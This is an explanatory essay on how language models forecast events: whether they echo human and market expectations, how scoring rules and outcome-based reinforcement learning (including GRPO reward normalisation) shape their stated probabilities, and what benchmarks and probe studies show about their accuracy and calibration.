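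Tournament questions also need an outcome that everyone can agree on. Good Judgment argues that its clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data to look up. Someone has to decide what to ask about these before a forecaster can help, and tournaments don't test that step.

Decision-makers often want answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if they take some action, or how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the models of the time on such questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander believed AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. A new benchmark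 was still in preparation.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show whether the condition causes the outcome. A weak economy could help the Democrats win and then stay weak after the election. A forecaster would be right to expect a bad economy if they win, though voting for them wouldn't have caused it. Each election happens only once, so nobody can check what the other result would have led to. The institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on many times. They can then measure the true effect of the change, although forecasting success in a game may not carry over to politics.

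Forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance still happen about one time in twenty, so this miss means little on its own. Alexander is concerned that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, which is much harder to attribute to bad luck.

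## Do models forecast events or repeat what people expect?

The forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 included both people and AI systems. Their agreement would be stronger evidence for the forecast if the two groups had reached their numbers independently. But language models learn from text full of human predictions, so the AI systems may have picked up both the low number and the mistake behind it from people.

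A base model may repeat what people expect because it is trained to predict what documents say, as in the earlier example of the pundit's column. Further training and a harness can change how a model reaches its forecast, but human opinion can still influence that forecast through the training text or the news articles that the harness finds.

### Three possible targets

A model's forecast could be an estimate of one person's forecast, of the crowd's forecast, or of the true chance, meaning the best probability anyone could have given with the information available that day. For an event with a true chance p, the average Brier score is

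expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + bias² + variance

The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's unpredictability, so no forecaster can avoid it. Bias is how far the average forecast is from p, and variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around that average.

Suppose the true chance is 70%, and people's forecasts average 60% with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their shared bias is then −0.1 and their variance is 0.04.

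| What the model gives | p(1 − p) | Bias² | Variance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random person's forecast | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| The average of everyone's forecasts | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |
| The true chance | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Copying a random person scores slightly worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Copying the average answer beats most people without any insight they lack, because averaging removes the scatter in their answers. But it keeps the bias they share, and a bias of this size is rarely detectable from scores. The gap between 0.22 and 0.21 would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions like this one.

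The same arithmetic explains why forecasting systems average several runs. For *AIA Forecaster*, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score on ForecastBench questions from 0.118 to 0.114. Averaging couldn't remove the model's tendency to hedge, such as giving 60% to an event with an 85% chance. To correct this, the developers multiplied the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%, and the score improved to 0.108. This only works if the direction of the bias is known. Other models, like those tested on the Kalshi questions, are overconfident, and the same correction would make their forecasts worse.

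Combining different models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that training with DPO pushes models towards the same preferred outputs. If the errors of several models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them leaves at least half of the error variance.

A market price is also an imperfect measure of what the crowd believes, as Li and colleagues mention. This matters when traders disagree. In a market of 100 traders who each bet $1, 70 might believe an event has a 72% chance and the other 30 might believe it has a 10% chance. At a price of 70 cents, the 70 optimists can buy 100 contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. The 30 pessimists can buy 100 contracts that pay $1 if it doesn't, at 30 cents each. The market therefore balances at 70%, even though the traders' average belief is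 only about 53%.

### Does predicting people limit a model to human ability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that a model trained to predict human text can become better than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, if a text gives a product of two primes, such as RSA-2048, and then the primes, predicting the primes means factoring the product. Scientific papers report results that researchers had to discover by experiment, and news stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Predicting such text with very low log loss would require abilities that the writers didn't need.

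Yudkowsky also argues that people make errors without foreseeing them, while a predictor has to work out which errors a particular person will make. A predictor that can do this is less error-prone than the person it predicts.

Paul Christiano agrees that a perfect predictor would be far more capable than a person, but he argues that the loss alone doesn't determine how a real model does its most useful thinking. The model may have learned to think well because that helps it predict what people would say, or its good thinking may itself consist of predicting what people would say. One could test this by asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict how a person would reason step by step about that outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human reasoning. Christiano expects each method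 to do better in some ways, since models have absorbed a lot about news stories that people don't know.

He also argues that we can't conclude much about a model that is far from perfect just because perfect prediction is difficult. In a game of rock paper scissors where players see their opponent's move in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random.

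Another critic adds that models have limited computing power, and that the way to predict a systematic human error that takes the least computation may be to repeat the reasoning that produced it, in which case the model actually shares the error.

Yudkowsky seems right that human ability sets no upper limit on what a text predictor can learn, but what it can learn doesn't determine what it will write. Given the start of a column, it should write the forecast the columnist would make, errors included, even if it could make a more accurate one.

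### Chess models that outplay their sources

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, a commenter asked how strong a model would be if it learned chess only from human games. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried this on a small scale in *Transcendence*, training models to predict moves in online games played only by people below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

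The models played better than the players they learned from only at a low temperature, where a model nearly always chooses the move it gives the highest probability. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% are split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that samples moves in these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it finds the best move nearly every time, because that is the most common one. But if the 60% all make the same mistake, the model will nearly always make it.

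Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised model that learns from equally weighted experts. If the model samples in proportion to the experts' choices, it can't do better on average than the best expert. At a low enough temperature it can, if and only if always taking the experts' most common choice would beat the best expert.

The players' mistakes must therefore differ enough for the majority to be right. The third model probably failed because the moves in its training games were less varied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who makes random errors. They stress that the effect only removes errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

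Running a model at low temperature is roughly like copying the average forecast, which removes scatter but keeps shared bias. But the model picks the most common number, not the average. If many people write "50%" when they have no idea, the model may write 50% even though the average forecast is 65%. Sampling many forecasts and averaging them avoids this.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this removal of noise from skill selection and skill generalization, two other ways a model can surpass its sources. A forecasting model could use skill selection by following economists on inflation and epidemiologists on outbreaks. That would remove the biases of people forecasting outside their own fields, but correcting a mistake that everyone makes would take some kind of generalization.

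### How closely do models follow the market?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems match superforecasters, but this doesn't show where the systems' forecasts come from. ForecastBench gives some models the market price in the prompt, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several just copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying was enough to rank it first among the models on market questions, ahead of newer ones. The prices were typically ten days old, and current ones would have been more accurate.

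A high correlation doesn't prove copying, however. Two excellent forecasters who never spoke to each other would also agree closely. Withholding the price is a better test, and the developers of *AIA Forecaster* did this for 76 market questions from ForecastBench. They also blocked the largest prediction market websites, so the system couldn't look the price up. These are the Brier scores:

| | Price withheld | Price in the prompt |
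|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model would have done better to submit that price unchanged than to adjust it. With search, it beat the price without seeing it, so it can't simply have copied it. It may still have read other people's expectations in the news, and its lead over the market could be luck, since the backtest had so few questions, or leakage.

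On the developers' harder set of 1,610 questions from markets with more trading, the system scored 0.126 and the price scored 0.111. An average of the two, with two thirds of the weight on the price, scored better than either, at 0.106. A forecast that only copied the price with some random error would have added nothing, so the system must have contributed information that the price lacked.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, reports a much less favourable result for ordinary models. It covers 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It predicts outcomes first from the market price alone, then from the price and the model's forecast together, and measures how much adding the forecast reduces the log loss. The reduction was about 0.001 per question and didn't grow between 2024 and 2026. For 23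 superforecasters in the one round with human data, it was about 0.09.

The superforecasters answered only 56 different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They could also read the news, while most of the models relied on older information from their training. Outside developers submitted systems with research tools, and these added slightly more than the ordinary models. That result is fragile, but it fits with *AIA Forecaster*, where search was decisive.

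Ranking models by how much they beat the market wouldn't show which ones add information. The Vaticinus paper points out that if all the models answer the same questions, comparing them with the market subtracts the same number from every score and leaves the order unchanged. For instance, suppose a market scores 0.22 on events with a 70% chance, because its price has an error variance of 0.01. A model that copies the price also scores 0.22, and averaging it with the market doesn't improve the score. An independent model with an error variance of 0.02 scores 0.23 and ranks lower, but averaging it with the market gives 0.2175, which is better than either alone.

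For a model without access to news, an older market price can be a fairer comparison than the closing price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared 15 models with the market on 208 questions from Manifold, using both the closing price and the last price before each model's cutoff. The older price could also help show whether a model only repeats the expectations in its training text. If it does, its forecasts should be closer to the price at its cutoff than to later prices.

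### What happens when the crowd is wrong?

A model that forecasts independently should sometimes be right when the crowd is badly wrong. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question was worse by 0.3, the average ForecastBench entry's was worse by about 0.2. Models therefore tend to do badly on the same questions as the market.

This doesn't show copying on its own, because genuine surprises hurt independent forecasters too. If an event with a true chance of 10% happens, a forecaster who correctly gave it 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81, the same as a market that gave it 10%. Selecting the crowd's failures afterwards also favors anyone who disagreed with the crowd, whatever their reason. For example, a program that answered 50% to everything would beat the crowd on every question where the crowd had leaned the wrong way.

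Sorting questions by something known before the outcome is fairer. When Dominus sorted them by price, the average entry compared best with the market where the price was near 50%. This is consistent with some independent judgement on uncertain questions, though half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A more direct test would select questions where the model's forecast differed from the market price and check which was closer to the outcome. The weighted average in *AIA Forecaster* is a similar test, because it gives the system weight only if its forecasts tend to differ from the price in the right direction.

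### Human forecasts as the standard

Some researchers use human forecasts as the answers that models should match. *AIA Forecaster* did this for 1,750 prediction markets that were still open, scoring its system by how far its forecasts were from the market price. The system came closer to the price with search than without it. This is a useful quick check, but a system that forecast more accurately than the market would score worse for differing from the price.

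Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, built a whole benchmark on this idea, with 2,256 questions from Metaculus. For yes/no questions, they compare the model's confidence with a "gold confidence", which they calculate from the probability P that the crowd gave to the correct outcome just before the question resolved:

gold confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P)

The gold confidence is 0.50 if the crowd gave the correct outcome 50%, 0.70 if it gave 90%, and 0.73, the highest possible value, if it gave 100%. A model that gives the correct outcome 100%, just as the crowd did, therefore loses points for being too confident.

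The formula also depends on the outcome, which no forecaster knows. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 70% chance and is perfectly calibrated. The gold confidence is 0.62 if the event happens and 0.32 if it doesn't, so a model would get its best average score by stating 53%, even though 70% is both the crowd's forecast and the true chance.

The published scores may not follow this formula. One model has an average score of 0.99, which would require the crowd to have given the correct outcomes a probability of about 1% on average. Another problem is that the crowd's last forecast draws on news that came out long after the models' training ended. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters' errors can be correlated, which would put shared human bias into the standard.

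*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses human forecasts more carefully. Its Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a corrected forecast. The corrected forecast is a spread of plausible probabilities, built from curves called Beta distributions, rather than a single probability. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but the second is much wider, so it expresses more doubt about the 60%. The calibrator learns how wide the spread should be from how much human forecasters disagreed, because each event happens only once and its outcome can't show which width is right.

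The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested on 1,614 later ones. Claude Sonnet 4's own forecasts scored 0.146. The calibrator improved this to 0.128 when it learned only from outcomes, and to 0.125 when it also learned from human forecasts. For three other models, adding human forecasts improved the score by 0.001 to 0.003. The gains from human forecasts are about the size of the variation between training runs, but every model improved.

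The earlier example shows why human forecasts can help. When an event has a 70% chance, the average squared distance between its outcome (0 or 1) and that chance is 0.21. The squared distance for the crowd's 60% forecast is only 0.01, so the forecast is much more informative than one outcome. But more data reduces the error in outcomes without reducing the crowd's bias. After 21 similar events, the share that happened is about as accurate as the crowd's forecast, and with more events it becomes more accurate. Human forecasts are therefore most useful where comparable events are rare and the crowd has a good record.

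Dai and colleagues also tested what happens when the human forecasts are wrong. When they raised every human forecast in the training data by 10 percentage points, Claude's corrected score worsened from 0.126 to 0.137. This increase of 0.011 is close to the 0.01 expected from squaring the bias, even though the calibrator also learned from outcomes. When they moved the human forecasts halfway towards 50%, the score worsened to 0.157, worse than Claude's uncorrected score. Lowering every forecast by 10 points did no harm, but 83% of the test events didn't happen, so this set favoured lower forecasts.

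Another weakness of the Polymarket data is that it didn't include individual traders' forecasts, so the researchers used the prices over a question's lifetime instead. A price that climbs from 20% to 95% as news comes in then looks like disagreement among traders, although they may have agreed the whole time.

### What does a request for an expert's forecast ask for?

Many forecasting prompts tell the model that it is a superforecaster. Taken literally, this is a request for the forecast of one better-than-average person. Suppose that in the 70% example, experts have a bias of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that copies one expert would then score about 0.221, no better than the averaged forecast of ordinary people. Averaging many simulated experts would score about 0.211, which is close to the best possible score.

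But the model has to be able to simulate the experts. It can imitate their style, such as starting from how often similar events happen, without having their judgement. It has to do most of the forecasting itself to predict the number an excellent forecaster would give to a new question. If it knows something that experts don't, it has to leave that out to answer as they would. Similarly, the fictional Jerome Powell's inflation figures were closer to what households expected than to what happened.

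A tuned model may treat "you are a superforecaster" as an instruction to be careful and give its own best estimate, rather than as a role to play, in which case the role does little harm. To test this, researchers could ask the same model what probability a superforecaster would give, what the market price is, and how likely the event is. If the answers are always the same, the role makes no difference. If they differ, comparing them with what happened will show which request gives the best forecasts.

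## What changes when a model is trained on outcomes instead of text?

A model trained only on text has learned to match what people write, whatever role a prompt assigns it. Developers can train it further by asking for the probabilities of events whose outcomes are now known, scoring its answers against those outcomes, and rewarding the more accurate answers. In this further training, a bank's collapse counts as one event, however many newspapers report it.

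### What each kind of training rewards

Log loss on text is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often texts continue in each way, which is 69% for a collapse in the bank example. With the Brier score, suppose a forecaster states a probability q for an event whose true chance is p. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if q = p, so the best answer for the bank is 20%. The expected log reward on outcomes is also highest when the forecast equals the true chance. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper.

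### One round of training

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, use a procedure that most work in this area shares:

1. Collect questions about events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, and pick a forecast date for each.
2. Give the model the question and news published up to that date, but nothing later.
3. Have the model reason and state a probability, several times for each question.
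4. Score each probability against the outcome, which a separate model looks up in later news.
5. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average scores for that question become more likely, along with the reasoning before them, and the rest become less likely.

The comparison in the last step comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method DeepSeek developed for mathematics problems. Suppose the model gives four different answers about the bank. The table shows each answer's reward (its negative Brier score) minus the average reward of the four.

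| Answer | If the bank survives | If it collapses | Average, at a 20% chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.115 | −0.285 | +0.035 |
| 20% | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.045 |
| 30% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.115 |

If a bank has a 20% chance of failing, it survives in four cases out of five, and in those cases training favours an overconfident forecast of 10% over the correct 20%. The correct forecast scores better on average only because the 10% forecast receives a much larger penalty in the fifth case, when the bank fails.

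This kind of training removes the ambiguity of a future-dated newspaper article. The model gets a question, a date and some news, and its reward depends only on the outcome, so it isn't rewarded for writing what a columnist might invent. In a second paper, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also warn the model in the prompt that the question's date may fall after its knowledge cutoff, and tell it to rely on the supplied news.

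### How normalising rewards shifts the target

Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that easy and hard problems have similar effects on the model. In the bank example, the standard deviation is 0.14 if the bank survives and 0.24 if it collapses. This weakens the rare, large penalty more than the frequent, small reward, so the 10% answer becomes the best of the four on average.

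Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the probability that training then aims for. For an outcome with probability p whose rewards have standard deviation σ, it is approximately

(p / σ) / (the sum of p / σ over all outcomes)

For the bank, this gives (0.2 / 0.24) / (0.2 / 0.24 + 0.8 / 0.14), or about 13% instead of 20%. The standard deviations change with the model's answers, so the target can keep moving. With more than two outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious.

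In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already shown an extreme case of this with two outcomes. They trained a tiny model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden chance of "yes". With the division, the model gave the lowest available probability, 1%, to every category whose chance was below 50%, and the highest, 99%, to every category whose chance was above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. A language model predicting the results of gene experiments showed the same problem, with an error of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

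The damage doesn't show up in accuracy, because the model still gives the likelier outcome a probability above 50%. Ye and colleagues trained a forecaster with and without the division and found that the division worsened its Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often its top choice was right.

### Results on real questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and news headlines. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the probability scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, that share fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched into Chinese or became gibberish. They added penalties for both, and for answers without an explanation. They also showed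 the model each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it could learn the outcomes themselves.

They then added 100,000 automatically generated questions and tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. ReMax, another training method, leaves out the division.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
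| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Only the combined forecast was significantly more accurate than o1, and some of its lead may come from the averaging. Both trained models were still much less accurate than the market.

*Future-as-Label* trained a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions with a log reward. Training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 generated ones. Calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and from 0.17 to 0.06, respectively. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size and did not have this training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model helped little or not at all, so the training did more than reduce random variation between forecasts.

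However, the original model was hardly better than answering 50% every time, so it could improve just by moving its forecasts towards the base rate, the overall frequency with which events happen. In a larger set that the same group built later, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would score 0.204. If the share was similar among the 500 generated questions, the trained model's 0.198 is barely better than that. Much of its improvement on these questions may therefore have come from moving towards the base rate.

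Other results show that models can learn more than the base rate. On the larger set, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* reports an improvement from 0.186 to 0.165 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with a Brier reward. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the trained model assigns the first a higher probability 75% of the time, up from 72%. Lowering every forecast by the same amount would not improve this measure. This gain is small, though, and much of the improvement in score seems to come from better calibration.

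In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic trained the same model on about 10,000 questions and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. On a scale where forecasting 50% on every question scores 0, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models. Forecasting the previous tournament's base rate on every question scored 22.3. But the training questions ran to December 2025, so the news supplied with them could have reported events from the test period, which would be a form of lookahead bias.

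### Finding evidence and using it

In most of these studies, the model received its news ready-made. Ye and colleagues let the model search for itself. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 1,028 Polymarket events, asking about most of them on several dates before they resolved. The model could search and read only articles available by each date. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version adds up the errors over all possible answers, as Brier's original did, so it isn't comparable with the scores above. Equal probabilities for every answer scored 0.771.)

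One study divides a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap, from failing to find evidence, and a reporting gap, from giving the wrong probability for the evidence it has. To separate the two, the study saved the articles found by the original model and those found by the trained model, then had both models forecast from each set without tools.

| Who makes the forecast | Original model's articles | Trained model's articles |
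|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and using them better improved it by about 0.06. Two other companies' models also did slightly better with the trained model's articles. Even without articles, the trained model beat the original by 0.035, so it probably also learned a better starting point for any question, such as more realistic base rates.

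### Questions made from the news

People write too few forecasting questions to train a large model, so *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write them from about 248,000 news articles. The answers are names or places. One question, for example, was who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. Over 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained their own answer, and training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worse. After filtering, 52,183 of 745,000 questions remained. Training on these gave the model a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions from later months. Its calibration also improved on ordinary knowledge tests, so outcome training may repair some of the miscalibration that chat training causes.

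The choice of reward also affected how often the model ventured an answer. The model received 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer given with confidence q, and −q² for a wrong one. If its best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is at most p². A guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth only 0.0025, and the model learned to answer "Unknown" on about 40% of questions. Adding a point for every correct answer cut this to about 4%. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model still maximized its expected reward by stating its true confidence in its answer.

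News-based questions can also bring back the reporting factor. Suppose a developer wrote a question about the bank whenever an article reported its fate. The bank would have collapsed in 69% of these questions, and the Brier reward would move the model's forecast towards 69%, just as training on text does. The reward favours the event's actual probability only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the outcome. Asking who will become prime minister mostly avoids this problem, as does the earlier question of who wins an election. *Future-as-Label* writes its questions from news published before the forecast date, which should help, but it drops questions whose outcome it can't establish, and a bank's quiet survival may be harder to establish than its collapse.

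### Learning from luck

A single outcome doesn't show how likely it was. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. A model that correctly gives a six a one-in-six chance never receives the highest reward. To test how much this matters, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and replaced it with the result of a single random draw with that chance. In one run, the model learned nearly as well as if it had seen the real answers. In another, with different draws, it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

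Levy therefore used market prices as the target. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters then came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this measures agreement with the market, not accuracy about events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests training on prices where similar events are rare and on outcomes where they are common. This fits the earlier calculation, in which about 21 similar events were as informative as the crowd's forecast. The forum post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes a switch from prices to outcomes because prices, although they made training steadier, also brought in the market's limits and biases.

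In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) leave outcomes out of the reward. They had found, in a check of 150 forecasts, that those with reasoning errors were correct about as often as those without. Instead, another model grades the search, the use of evidence and the reasoning without seeing the outcome. Their best model scored 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, against 0.184 for GPT-5.5, but that model also had a new harness and had first learned from example forecasts. In a separate test on 126 Polymarket questions, the graded training improved the score by only 0.015 with one algorithm and 0.002 with another. This approach avoids the wait for outcomes, but it rewards whatever the grader approves of, so the forecast that earns the highest reward is not guaranteed to be the probability of the event.

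### What a model knows and what it states

Rewarding a model based on the probabilities it states should train it to state probabilities that reflect the information it has. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) tested how well this had worked in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast with rewards for checkable answers. The study used probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer will turn out right.

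The model was overconfident. Answers it rated about 93% likely to be right were right 70% of the time, and those it rated about 75% likely were right 44% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. But the two were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so the probe mostly put the same information on a more accurate scale. Correcting the stated probabilities with known outcomes might have worked as well. In a mathematics test with another model trained for calibration, corrected stated probabilities did slightly better than the probe.

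GLM-4.5-Air, which had no forecasting training in this study, gives better evidence that a model's stated probabilities can leave out information its internal activity contains about its chances of being right. A probe of that activity gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated probabilities. A clear difference remained when the researchers removed cases where the model had already stated a probability during its reasoning. Outcome training may close this gap, since the trained forecaster didn't have it, but these are different models. Comparing one model before and after training would be a better test.

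The written reasoning also doesn't fully explain the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 23% of the cases where this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the reasoning didn't change beyond its normal variation. When they made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only about two percentage points. Outcome training rewards the reasoning and the forecast together, so it may reinforce arguments that had little effect on the forecast.

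### Where outcomes give little signal

Most past events are useless for this training because the model has read about them. As Lee and colleagues point out, a model that remembers an answer can earn the reward without searching or reasoning. Even recent questions can have this problem. Chandak and colleagues used some that resolved as early as January 2024. Their model has no official cutoff, but its answers sometimes put the cutoff at June 2024. The period between the cutoff and the present is short and may be unusual. For example, a model trained on economic questions from a boom may forecast badly in a recession.

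A model can also learn less from that period than the number of forecasts suggests. Ye and colleagues got 3,965 training forecasts from 1,028 events, but all the forecasts for one event share one outcome. Asking about an event on several dates did help, most for forecasts made more than two weeks before it.

Rare events are especially hard to learn from. If an event has a 1% chance, a model that forecasts 0.1% has a Brier score only 0.00008 worse, on average, than one that forecasts 1%. That difference would reach twice its standard error after about 2,000 independent questions of this kind, or about 1,100 with the log score. Mantic found that training with the log score was less stable, probably because a single surprise can produce a huge penalty.

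Training on outcomes also can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a test in which a model has seen a key fail twice and can switch to a hammer. When the switch was rare in the training text, the base model gave it a small probability, and reinforcement learning cut that probability by a quarter to a half. The test involved actions rather than stated probabilities, but a forecaster that always gives the bank 1% would have the same problem if the right answer were 20%.

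Training a model to make long-range forecasts requires outcomes that arrive long after its cutoff. The questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* covered 7 to 90 days, and those in *Future-as-Label* covered days to several weeks. To train on two-year forecasts like the one about the bank, developers need a model with a cutoff at least two years in the past. They could use an older model, but Lee and colleagues note that it would be less capable and lack recent knowledge.
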